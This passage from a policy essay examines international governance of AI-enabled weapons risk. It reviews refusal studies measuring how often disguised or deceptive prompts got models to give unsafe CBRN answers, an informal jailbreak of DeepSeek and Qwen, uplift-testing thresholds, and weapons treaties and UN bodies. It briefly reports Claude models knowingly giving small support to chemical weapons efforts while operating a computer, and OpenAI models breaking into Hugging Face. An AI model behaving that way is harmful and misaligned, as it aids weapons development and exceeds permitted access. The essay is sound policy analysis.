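Volz names two people who reviewed the report before publication, both of whom had worked on biosecurity or weapons policy in the US government. One of them, Andrew Weber, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes well beyond the report's evidence, and the report doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons,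 and he urged denying their researchers access to such models. Five days after the report came out, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about AI and biological weapons, and the spokesman didn't mention the weapons in his answer.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative worries that if American leaders say AI could give them overwhelming power and also try to deny China access to the technology, Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States is preparing something hostile, perhaps even in biology. Each side would then see the other's precautions as threats. A company report can add to that suspicion even if it is accurate.

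Anthropic could see this activity, which is a strong reason to keep developers involved in detecting misuse, but a weaker reason to let one developer decide alone what the evidence means. Anthropic says it shared the findings about the military institute with other AI companies and government authorities, but doesn't say which governments. A duty to report such cases to several governments, or to a body they all trusted, would preserve this information sharing and make the judgment less one-sided. However, if a state was behind the research, telling that state would warn it.

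### Tests of whether models refuse

Misuse reports cover only what companies notice. Outsiders can learn more by asking many models the same dangerous questions. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading commercial models with 380 prompts in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*. They generated 200 of the prompts themselves, 50 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and took the other 180 from an existing benchmark. Each model received every prompt in three forms: directly, in disguised wording, and inside a more elaborate deception. Two raters classed the 11,400 responses as safe or unsafe.

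On the researchers' own prompts, the median rate of unsafe answers was 33.8% for direct requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for the elaborate deception. Rates varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe answers between 2% and 28% of the time, depending on the form of the request, while Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, did so between 89% and 96% of the time. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 27% on direct requests to 84% under the elaborate deception, and the rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 17% to 86%.

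These models are now old, so the figures provide little evidence about current products. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and has a commercial interest in finding vulnerabilities. They counted unsafe answers without testing whether anyone could use them. Mistral Small is a small model, and some of its unsafe answers may have been wrong.

Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had switched on stronger weapons safeguards as a precaution, did best. The study can't show that those safeguards were the reason, but it does show that much better performance was possible with 2025 technology. OpenAI and Meta also had safety frameworks, but their models failed most of the harder tests. This doesn't necessarily mean the companies broke a promise, because a threshold policy requires the strongest safeguards only for models the company considers dangerous enough.

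Good results in a chat window may not carry over to other uses. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found in its own tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some settings where they operate a computer. They sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts to develop chemical weapons. To its credit, Anthropic published this finding even though it reflected badly on its products, but users already had both models by then.

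### DeepSeek and Qwen

There is less evidence on Chinese models. In late 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, tried a well-known trick on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both gave instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives and a biological agent. The group says OpenAI had fixed the same weakness long before, and closed the group's accounts after it tried one of the prompts.

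This was an informal check. The China Media Project gives no success rate and doesn't explain how it established that the instructions were accurate. DeepSeek's own technical papers provide a more useful figure. Such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem, but the China Media Project got its answers through DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably active. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models, and a control on the website wouldn't protect those copies.

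The group asks why a country so intent on regulating AI lags on such a basic matter. This may be partly because Chinese rules barely cover weapons. State regulation, which Chinese officials prefer to company self-regulation, doesn't produce models that refuse weapons requests unless it requires the right tests. Western developers have little reason to feel superior, since several of their models did badly under pressure in the same year.

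### When help counts as uplift

Refusal tests don't measure uplift. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and deciding in advance how big a difference matters. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for setting that threshold in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Most of them worked on responsible AI at Amazon, and others were weapons specialists at Nemesys Insights.

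Researchers tested an Amazon model before its release by recruiting 527 people, most of whom knew a little relevant science but were not experts. Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and target. One group planned with the model from the start. A second had only the internet and an ordinary search engine. A third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise their plans on the second. The researchers could therefore measure whether the model helped people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

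Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. They judged whether each stage was accurate, complete and likely to succeed, and how likely the whole plan was to work. Under the proposed rule, a gain counts as material uplift if it passes two tests:

- It is statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- It is at least 10% of the scale, so about one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability.

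The gain has to pass both tests for new plans and for revised ones. The experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction, which turned out to be a very different measure.

| Type of weapon | Model-assisted plans with instruction rated expert-level | Confirmed material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

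In chemistry, the model often gave expert-level instruction, but participants' technical scores didn't rise enough to count as uplift. Some participants could presumably have found similar information online, and others may not have been able to use what they were told. A test like Kumar and colleagues' would record many of the model's answers as failures, while a policy based only on uplift might allow them.

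Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filter. The team reports that the model no longer exceeded any of the thresholds in a repeat of the test.

The rule improves on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which most frameworks leave without a number. But because it is based on absolute gains, it is a poor fit for rare catastrophes, where doubling a small probability can matter a great deal. By the lower of the experts' average estimates, a biological plan written with the model had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. If the model had doubled that chance from 1.3%, the gain on this measure would have been 1.3 percentage points, far below the threshold of ten. Another measure, such as accuracy, might have caught the change.

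Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can carry out the plans to see whether they would work. Accountability is also a problem, because Amazon staff helped write the criteria, ran the test and reported that the repaired model had passed. They don't name the model, so an outsider could reuse the method but couldn't check the result.

### Why testing goes model by model

Amazon's model exceeded the radiological threshold before the extra training and fell below it afterwards. Anthropic's weakest models answered a bird flu researcher whom its stronger ones would have refused. A result applies only to one model with one set of safeguards, and it can change within weeks. A result for one type of weapon also doesn't apply to others, as the table shows.

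The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention don't specify which novices a regulator should recruit to test for uplift, what tools to give the comparison group or how large a gain to tolerate. Neither convention covers radiological weapons, the only type for which Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift.

If diplomats wrote the numbers into a new treaty, they would soon need to change them. Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate their own scoring, scenarios and thresholds as models improve. This need for revision is the best argument for leaving the details to people who work with the models.

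A treaty or a national law could have an independent body, rather than the developer's employees, set and update the thresholds, and could give that body access to models before release. Governments can't easily compare what companies currently report. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of companies' reports on their models, which found that none met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

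### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Some models may be too dangerous for general release but very useful to certain people, and someone has to decide who gets access. In April 2026 Anthropic made that decision itself for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it restricted the model to organizations it had selected, which were to use it to secure their own software under a program called Project Glasswing. The case isn't about weapons, but it is a good test of the legitimacy objection.

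Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to withhold the model from general release. A general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and no international body could have chosen the recipients instead. People outside the program also benefited, because a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

Choosing the recipients is harder to defend as a purely private matter. The selected organizations could look for weaknesses in their own systems with a tool that others lacked. A bank or hospital that ran its own software but wasn't selected didn't get this help, and it could neither vote on the decision nor appeal it. If a government had distributed a defensive technology this way, other governments would have treated it as foreign policy.

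The same question now arises in biology. Anthropic concludes from its five cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Filters can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher when both ask the same thing, so the company wants to check accounts and institutions as well. This seems right on safety grounds, but a flu laboratory in an unsupported country would probably fail the check before anyone looked at its work, even if it was trying to protect its population from the next pandemic.

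Letting Washington decide wouldn't necessarily help that laboratory, since the US government cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June. A better arrangement might have the developer judge how dangerous the model is and a multinational body judge which laboratories can be trusted with it, using published criteria and allowing appeals. The developer would still have to accept that body's approval of a laboratory in a country the developer or its government distrusts.

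## How fast and how specific weapons treaties have been

Governments would have to agree on a multinational body's rules before it could decide which laboratories get access to an AI model. Defenders of company frameworks think treaties are too slow and too general for this.

States have taken between seven months and about 17 years to bring rules on weapons of mass destruction into force, and one long negotiation failed.

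| Instrument | Start | End | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | British draft, July 1969 | In force, March 1975 | 5 years 8 months | A ban without inspections |
| CWC | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | In force, April 1997 | About 17 years | A ban with declarations and inspections |
| Verification protocol to the BWC | First talks, 1995 | US rejection, July 2001 | About 6½ years | No agreement |
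| Security Council Resolution 1540 | US proposal, September 2003 | Adoption, April 2004 | 7 months | Binding duties for all states, without inspections |
| New nerve agents in the CWC Schedules | First proposal, October 2018 | In force, June 2020 | 20 months | Wider declarations and inspections |
| BWC working group | Creation, December 2022 | Final session, December 2026 | 4 years | A report still under negotiation when the session opened |

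Governments finished fastest when they left out verification or, in the case of the nerve agents, when an inspection system already existed.

### The two conventions

Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1969, and by August 1971 American and Soviet diplomats had agreed on a text. President Nixon had already renounced the weapons, and the negotiators saved time by leaving out inspections. That omission made it easier for the Soviet Union to join the convention and then secretly expand its own program through Biopreparat.

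The CWC took much longer. A working group began discussing it in Geneva in 1980, and negotiators finished the text in September 1992. Much of the delay came from the Cold War. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspections until 1987, and until May 1991 the United States wanted to keep a small stockpile while other states with chemical weapons remained outside the treaty. After both had dropped these positions, negotiators took about 16 months to finish. The treaty then needed 65 ratifications and came into force on April 29, 1997, four days after China and the United States ratified it.

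By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every chemical weapons stockpile they had declared, with inspectors watching. But if a negotiation had begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and took as long as the convention's, it would end in 2039.

### The failed protocol, 1995 to 2001

In 1995 members of the BWC began negotiating a protocol to add measures the convention lacked, including declarations, visits and investigations. By early 2001 the draft contained around 1,400 square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On March 30 the chair, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, offered a 210-page compromise. According to Rissanen's *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (2001), about forty countries had shown support for it by the end of the spring session.

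Under Tóth's text, a state would have had to declare, among other things, any biodefense site that studied subjects such as virulence and either employed more than 15 people or used 15 person-years of work. Another rule was meant to cover smaller sites with more than two people. So diplomats can write numerical thresholds, which few AI companies have done for weapons uplift. But these thresholds were based on staffing. If AI allows two people to do work that once took fifteen, a threshold of this kind will miss more and more of the sites it was meant to cover, and changing it would require new negotiations.

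On July 25, 2001, the head of the American delegation, Donald Mahley, said the United States could not support the draft protocol "even with changes". Whitehair and Brugger report his reasons in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. He argued that inspections could expose American companies' secrets and would have almost no chance of finding anything useful at a suspicious site abroad. A cheating state, he said, could hide its work at sites it did not have to declare. An internal review had found 37 problems with the draft.

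Both of his main arguments would come up again if a treaty sent inspectors to AI developers, which guard their methods closely. A state could also train a model at a site it hadn't declared.

In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims called the US decision to reject the protocol a huge mistake. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in the Clinton White House, wrote that Clinton's administration would have embraced it. According to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, diplomats knew that the United States was critical of the draft, but few expected it to reject the whole format of the negotiations as well.

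Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. They couldn't agree on a report on their work because they disagreed over whether it should blame Washington. At the review conference that autumn, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the chair suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from failing outright, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

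The episode supports the claim that treaties are slow, but it also gives some support to the explanation in *Qiushi* that part of the delay is the fault of governments that avoid multilateral rules. After six years, negotiators had a nearly complete text, and one government stopped it. But for anyone who has to decide what to do about a model next month, it makes little difference whether the delay comes from the difficulty of the subject or from one government. Any plan for an AI treaty has to allow for the same thing happening again.

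### What China sought and what it resisted

China's main demand in the protocol talks concerned trade. In February 2001, China and eight other countries, including India, Iran and Pakistan, wanted a panel that could review and overturn a state's refusal to export biotechnology, according to Brugger's *BWC Ad Hoc Group Meets With 'Mixed' Results*. Western governments replied that this would interfere with their sovereignty and export controls.

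Ward (2004), a critic of the talks, writes that developing countries and China had insisted on including trade and scientific cooperation in the negotiating mandate, and that the subject had little if anything to do with biological weapons. That seems too dismissive, because Article X of the convention promises cooperation on peaceful biology, and a country that can't buy equipment for making vaccines has a real complaint. The flu laboratory that can't get access to an advanced AI model would have a similar one. But the demand also made the protocol harder to finish, because it set states that sell biotechnology against states that want to buy it.

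China also wanted governments to declare past weapons programs going back to June 17, 1925, the date of the Geneva Protocol banning the use of such weapons, so that Japan would have to account for its wartime program in China. Tóth's text went back only to 1946.

Much of China's resistance concerned how compliance would be checked. It criticized Tóth's proposals on which sites states would have to declare, on "clarification visits" to settle doubts about a declaration, and on how states would decide to launch an investigation. It called his treatment of these subjects and of trade "one-sided". With fewer than 30 working days left, China and six other countries called for an immediate return to the draft with the 1,400 brackets. Rissanen notes that they didn't explain how this would settle anything faster.

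But China didn't end the talks. An official in Geneva told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country not to support the protocol at the last session. Because the United States refused first, China never had to decide whether to accept inspections it had criticized. The Acronym Institute reported that China called the American position "neither fair nor reasonable" at the review conference. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still says China participated actively and regretted the outcome.

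Since then China has asked for negotiations to restart. CGTN (2021), the state broadcaster, reported that China's disarmament ambassador made this appeal in September 2021. It also reported a joint statement on behalf of 123 countries in the Non-Aligned Movement that urged the United States to change course. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) told a UN committee that a verification mechanism was the most effective way to ensure compliance. He wanted the current talks to prepare for a return to full negotiations, and encouraged agreement on measures "including possible legally binding ones". China called more firmly for a binding protocol in its arms control white paper a month later.

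Shen didn't say which visits China would accept, who would order an investigation or what a laboratory would have to declare. China objected to Tóth's text on these same points, so its present call is hard to assess. Beijing may have changed its mind since 2001. It may also expect that American opposition will keep it from having to state its position.

### Doubts about China's own compliance

The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that the United States cannot tell whether China eliminated it as the Biological Weapons Convention requires. It has also raised concerns about research with possible military uses at Chinese military medical institutions. China denies ever having such a program, says it fully meets its obligations, and has repeatedly asked the United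 States to explain its own biological laboratories.

An older dispute concerns exports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Biological Overview* recounts that Madeleine Albright, as secretary of state, said her department had received reports of worrying transfers of goods with both civilian and military uses from Chinese entities to the Iranian government. Until the late 1990s, China strongly opposed the Australia Group, through which mostly Western states coordinate controls on such exports. China later accepted the need for controls and issued its own regulations on biological goods in October 2002.

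Washington has published little of the evidence behind its more recent concerns, so outsiders can't judge them properly. They can't judge Beijing's denial either, because no inspector has a right to visit. Beijing can fairly say that a verification protocol would help to settle the matter, but the clarification visits it criticized in 2001 were among the tools for settling it. Mahley's doubts about whether inspectors would find anything also apply to Chinese laboratories as much as to any others.

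### The BWC working group, 2022 to 2026

In December 2022 the convention's members broke what Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, called a 21-year deadlock. They created a working group on seven topics, including verification, scientific advances, trade and national laws. They encouraged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but it missed that date.

The timetable explains some of the delay. The group had 15 days a year for substantive talks, or 60 over four years, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily record by the analyst Richard Guthrie. That is about three months of full-time work, although diplomats also met informally between sessions. Governments could speed up such talks by meeting more often.

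But the group also works by consensus, so one delegation can hold up all the others. In February 2026, Guthrie thought only a few delegations were blocking progress. Delegates had provisionally agreed on about 75% of the draft report by the end of that session, and on 93.5% by late August. Even this agreement was fragile. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that on the opening day in August, delegates refused to confirm a good deal of wording they had accepted in informal meetings. The chair, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked what the informal meetings were for. No state has to stand by any paragraph until every state accepts the whole report.

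Some of the disputes were large. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and exporters and importers still disagreed about controls on trade, as they had in 2001. Others were very small. Delegates spent part of one morning establishing whether "biannually" in an earlier document meant twice a year or every two years. (It meant every two years, and only the English version was unclear.)

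The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the section on verification. Its position is somewhat unclear. AI Safety in China noted in late 2025 that President Trump and a senior State Department official had each spoken in favor of using AI to help verify the convention. The United States could support such tools without accepting a binding obligation to be verified.

Members agreed in February that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification, so if the working group succeeds, the immediate result on verification will be more talks. Meyer warned in August that some of the working group's other decisions might have to wait until the following review conference, in 2032, unless members found a way to carry them out immediately.

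The proposed science body might help sooner. In August delegates decided that it would report every year. It would include a committee of up to 25 experts and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects at 60 days' notice. AI would be an obvious subject, since Meyer opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that people had used it to design new viruses. But the experts would advise governments and couldn't order a developer to test a model.

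China also had a smaller aim in these talks, which was to keep a reference to the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists from 2021. The United States wanted to delete the reference. China had already given up the word "endorse" and said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". It evidently sees some value in voluntary rules in biology, even as it asks for a binding treaty. In 2001, Mahley had mentioned "codes of ethics" as one possible alternative to the protocol, so both governments have found voluntary codes useful at times.

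The final session opened on December 7, 2026, with five working days to finish. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it". Bencini had said in August that he was optimistic, but that failure might return members to where they were in 2021.

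### Twenty months for a list of nerve agents

In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Novichoks were not on the CWC's Schedules, although a Russian chemist had made the program public in 1992. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding some of them. Russia, which denied responsibility for the attack, made a rival proposal. Members adopted versions of both in November 2019, and the new entries, the first additions to the Schedules since the treaty took effect, came into force on June 7, 2020.

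This was quick by the standards of arms control. The CWC lets members change its technical annexes without a new round of ratifications. The change still took 20 months from the first proposal and 27 from the attack, even though specialists had known about the chemicals for a quarter of a century.

AI models can change a great deal in 20 months. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate held:

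- 20 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling ≈ 5.6 doublings
- 2 to the power 5.6 ≈ 47 (using the unrounded number of doublings)

If the best model could do one-hour tasks when a state proposed the amendment, the best model could do tasks of about 47 hours by the time the amendment came into force. Over the seven months that Resolution 1540 took, task length would roughly quadruple.

The figure of 47 depends heavily on the rate, which could rise or fall again. In January 2026 METR said the trend from 2019 to 2025 was a doubling about every seven months, which would give only a sevenfold increase over the period used for the figure of 47. It also warned that the trend depends somewhat on its choice of tasks, and that it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

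METR mostly measures performance on software tasks, which provides little direct evidence about weapons. A model can see that a program has failed and try again in seconds, whereas someone growing a pathogen may wait days to learn that it has died. Amazon's tests also showed that expert-level instruction doesn't always produce material uplift. A time horizon 47 times as long would not make a weapon 47 times as likely. The danger might hardly change for a year, then rise sharply when a model solved one difficult step.

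Even with these doubts, the example is a strong argument against writing test scores or capability thresholds into a treaty. If negotiators picked questions that the best models could barely answer, ordinary models might answer all of them by the time the amendment took effect. Anthropic, by contrast, has revised its whole policy about once every four months on average, though it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

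Still, an existing treaty body can work much faster than states can change a treaty. At Britain's request, OPCW experts collected samples in Salisbury, had them analyzed, and confirmed Britain's identification of the poison on April 12, 2018, less than six weeks after the attack. They needed no new agreement because the CWC already allowed members to ask for such help. The CWC suggests that states could agree slowly on a body and its powers, then let its staff set the tests and keep them up to date. But the OPCW's staff can't add a chemical to the Schedules on their own, and governments might be just as reluctant to let international officials decide what an AI company may release.

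### Resolution 1540

In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the UN Security Council for a resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on April 28, 2004. It requires every state to ban private individuals and groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others to do so. States must also control materials that could be used for these weapons. The resolution doesn't cover radiological weapons.

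States can therefore act in seven months on a danger close to the one the company frameworks address. But several conditions made this possible, and a treaty on AI might lack them.

All five permanent members of the Security Council saw terrorists with weapons of mass destruction as a threat to themselves. The attacks of September 2001 were still recent, and in February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. Unlike a treaty conference, the Council can also bind all UN members at once under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so nobody had to wait for ratifications.

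The resolution also sets few specific requirements. Governments must adopt "appropriate effective" laws and controls, and each largely decides what that means. A committee collects their reports but has no inspectors. Many states reported late, and some still carry out the resolution much better than others.

China voted for the resolution after the sponsors dropped wording about intercepting shipments that Beijing opposed. Shen mentioned it in October 2025, mainly to say that states should balance carrying it out with the peaceful use of technology.

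In theory, the Council could do the same for AI by requiring every state to make developers on its territory test advanced models for weapons uplift before release. This would answer much of the universality objection, because the requirement would come through the UN and cover Chinese and American companies alike. But it would still leave the details to national laws, which might be weak. The United States and China would also have more to lose than they did in 2004, because both want their own AI companies to win, whereas neither wanted to protect Khan's smuggling network.

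Resolution 1540 would also be an awkward example for anyone who makes the legitimacy objection. The UN has acted fastest on this subject when the fewest countries had a say, and here the fifteen members of the Security Council, five of them with a veto, adopted a rule for about 190 countries. Pakistan, then a member, questioned whether so small a group should legislate for everyone, but voted in favor. Xue Lan's principle of equal participation would count against this procedure almost as much as against a company's policy.

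### How general a weapons ban should be

A ban defined by purpose lasts longer than a list of banned weapons, and it already covers weapons designed by an AI model. The CWC already prohibited the Salisbury attack before Novichoks were added to its Schedules. The amendment that added them took 20 months and changed what states had to declare and what inspectors could check. The BWC's general wording has also helped it last, because a list of dangerous microbes written in 1972 would now be badly out of date.

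The ban doesn't help much with a decision about an AI model, because neither convention contains a test, a threshold or a release rule for models. Critics who call treaties too general are right about this, but it would be unfair to call it a failure of the ban, which negotiators wrote to govern weapons and the people who make them.

BWC members could address the gap without a new treaty. At the 2027 review conference, they could agree that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include supervising AI developers. Such a statement would need consensus and probably wouldn't be legally binding, and each government would still have to choose its own tests. But it would give a country with no AI industry some say in what other governments expect of their developers.

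AI work under the CWC hasn't reached that point. China and the OPCW held the organization's first training workshop on AI in Shanghai in June 2025, and a second Chinese workshop, themed "Trustworthy AI for responsible use", opened in Hangzhou on September 1, 2026. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reports that nearly 50 people from 31 countries came for four days of lectures, discussions, tabletop exercises and site visits.

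China's vice minister of industry and information technology, Xie Yuansheng, said in Hangzhou that AI brought both opportunities and challenges for enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention. He offered to develop AI tools with other countries to help prohibit chemical weapons, and to help developing countries improve their digital skills. This work is useful, and few governments have done as much of it under the treaty, but it mostly concerns how officials can use AI to carry out the convention. Xinhua doesn't report any proposal at Hangzhou to test whether AI models could help people make chemical weapons, or to set conditions for releasing the models.

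## What the UN-centred alternative has produced

Governments have also created bodies for AI itself. The main ones are a UN scientific panel, a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. None appears to have a mandate on weapons or any power to test a company's model.

### The new bodies

The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue together in August 2025, in Resolution 79/325. The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they write a summary of existing research, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could explain how a model might help someone grow a pathogen, but they couldn't tell a government or a company what to do about it. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting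 against.

The Dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss AI. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but nobody has to act on the summary. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. A country with no AI industry can speak there, which partly answers the universality objection, but the meeting puts no rules to a vote.

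The Assembly restricted both bodies to non-military matters. The panel could probably still write about the danger of a private person asking a chatbot about pathogens, since that is hardly a military matter, but not about a state's weapons program. It has no right to examine a model, so it would have to rely on what companies and researchers publish.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is separate from the UN. According to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), 29 countries signed up as founders on July 16, including Russia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia. That is about 15% of the UN's members. Two weeks later, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described the organization's work to diplomats in New York. China Daily (2026) reports that the organization will concentrate on policy dialogue, technical cooperation, uses of AI, and training and other help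 for countries with little AI.

| Body | Members | Work | Weapons mandate | Can test a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly summaries of research | No, non-military matters only | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Yearly discussion | No, non-military matters only | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states | Training, policy dialogue, technical help | None in Fu's account | Not in Fu's account |

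Fu listed the kind of work a development agency does, and it seems to match what many governments want. At the same briefing, a Zambian diplomat, Moses Jeres, said that most African countries lack computing power above all. Pakistan's ambassador asked for data, models and technical support as well as finished products. These requests are reasonable, but meeting them would do nothing to stop a model from helping with a weapon.

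The new organization is also in tension with China's earlier position. In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that countries must establish a mechanism for governing AI within the UN framework, with every country involved. Less than two years later, China and 28 other countries founded the organization outside that framework. Fu says it will complement the UN, which he again called the main channel, and that any country may join. The UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, spoke politely about the Shanghai conference but said the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance".

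Asked about regulation, Fu also said that too much would stifle innovation, but that giving companies free rein could expose societies to AI's dangers. This is close to the accountability objection, but it is an argument for regulating companies, which a national regulator could do without the UN.

### What the executives asked the Security Council for

The Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security on September 23, 2026. The speakers included Fu and other diplomats, the heads of three American AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel.

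Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council that one of the two main risks was misuse, including the development of biological weapons. (The other was losing control of AI.) According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he proposed:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
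- systems of evaluation and verification, so that states could assess the most advanced models and check that others were keeping their commitments
- common global standards for testing models, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security

The ban would be the easiest to agree on and would change the least, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make these weapons and Resolution 1540 requires states to extend the ban to private individuals. A text that named AI wouldn't by itself make anyone test a model, but it might still be useful if it led governments to accept that supervising AI developers is part of their existing duty.

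Verification would change much more, but governments failed to agree on it for biology in 2001. Some of it might be easier for AI, since inspectors could put a standard set of questions to a model in a few days, whereas a laboratory visit may reveal little about what the work is for. But most governments don't have the specialists to run such tests. If "states" assess the models, a handful of rich countries might run the tests and tell the others the results. An international body could test for everyone, but it would have to keep the most dangerous questions secret from some of its own members. Amodei's proposal, as Xinhua reported it, leaves open which of these would happen.

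Companies now measure their models against different baselines, a fault in the present frameworks that common standards would address. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for similar standards, including shared ways to measure capabilities and classify incidents. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into in July. He wanted companies to be required to share full records of what their AI agents do. He also warned of an imbalance "between a few companies and everyone else", as any of the Chinese critics might have done.

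The heads of the two companies with the highest-scoring safety frameworks told the UN Security Council that states should have common rules. Eight days earlier, a Chinese spokesman had said that individual countries or companies would find it hard to reach effective solutions alone, a view Amodei could also have expressed. This makes it hard to describe the dispute as American companies defending self-regulation against a China that wants states in charge.

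This doesn't mean he accepts the legitimacy objection. Someone might ask for rules between states because companies have no mandate to set them, or because a company that is careful on its own loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic gave the second reason when it dropped its promise to pause. A common standard would bind its competitors, including the Chinese ones, and a company that already runs such tests would spend less than most to comply. It would probably also have a large part in writing the standard.

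These interests give governments good reason to read any draft closely, but they don't make common tests a bad idea. Amodei also risked very little by making the request, because the Council was unlikely to grant it. Xinhua reports no decision from the meeting, and any permanent member could veto one. Anthropic would show more commitment by accepting an inspector it had not chosen, from an international body with Chinese staff.

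### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China moved faster by themselves. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to AI incidents. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) describes these as incidents that could threaten national security. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

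Within a week, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and China announced an agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical. The countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", while China called it AI. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November".

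The dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead it, according to a September 2026 explanation of the talks by China's Ministry of Commerce. They held a first exchange during the September round and agreed to hold another by the end of November. The ministry's explanation also covers tariffs, coal and passenger flights.

It helps that both men can reach their presidents quickly. But neither is responsible for biological security or weapons treaties, and a quarrel about tariffs could stop the AI talks too. The trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. The foreign ministry seems to have little to do with the dialogue. Asked on October 8 when it would meet, spokesperson Mao Ning referred a reporter to the department in charge, Beijing Daily reported.

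Neither the US nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* on the day of the announcement. By November 17, they still had not defined one or said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

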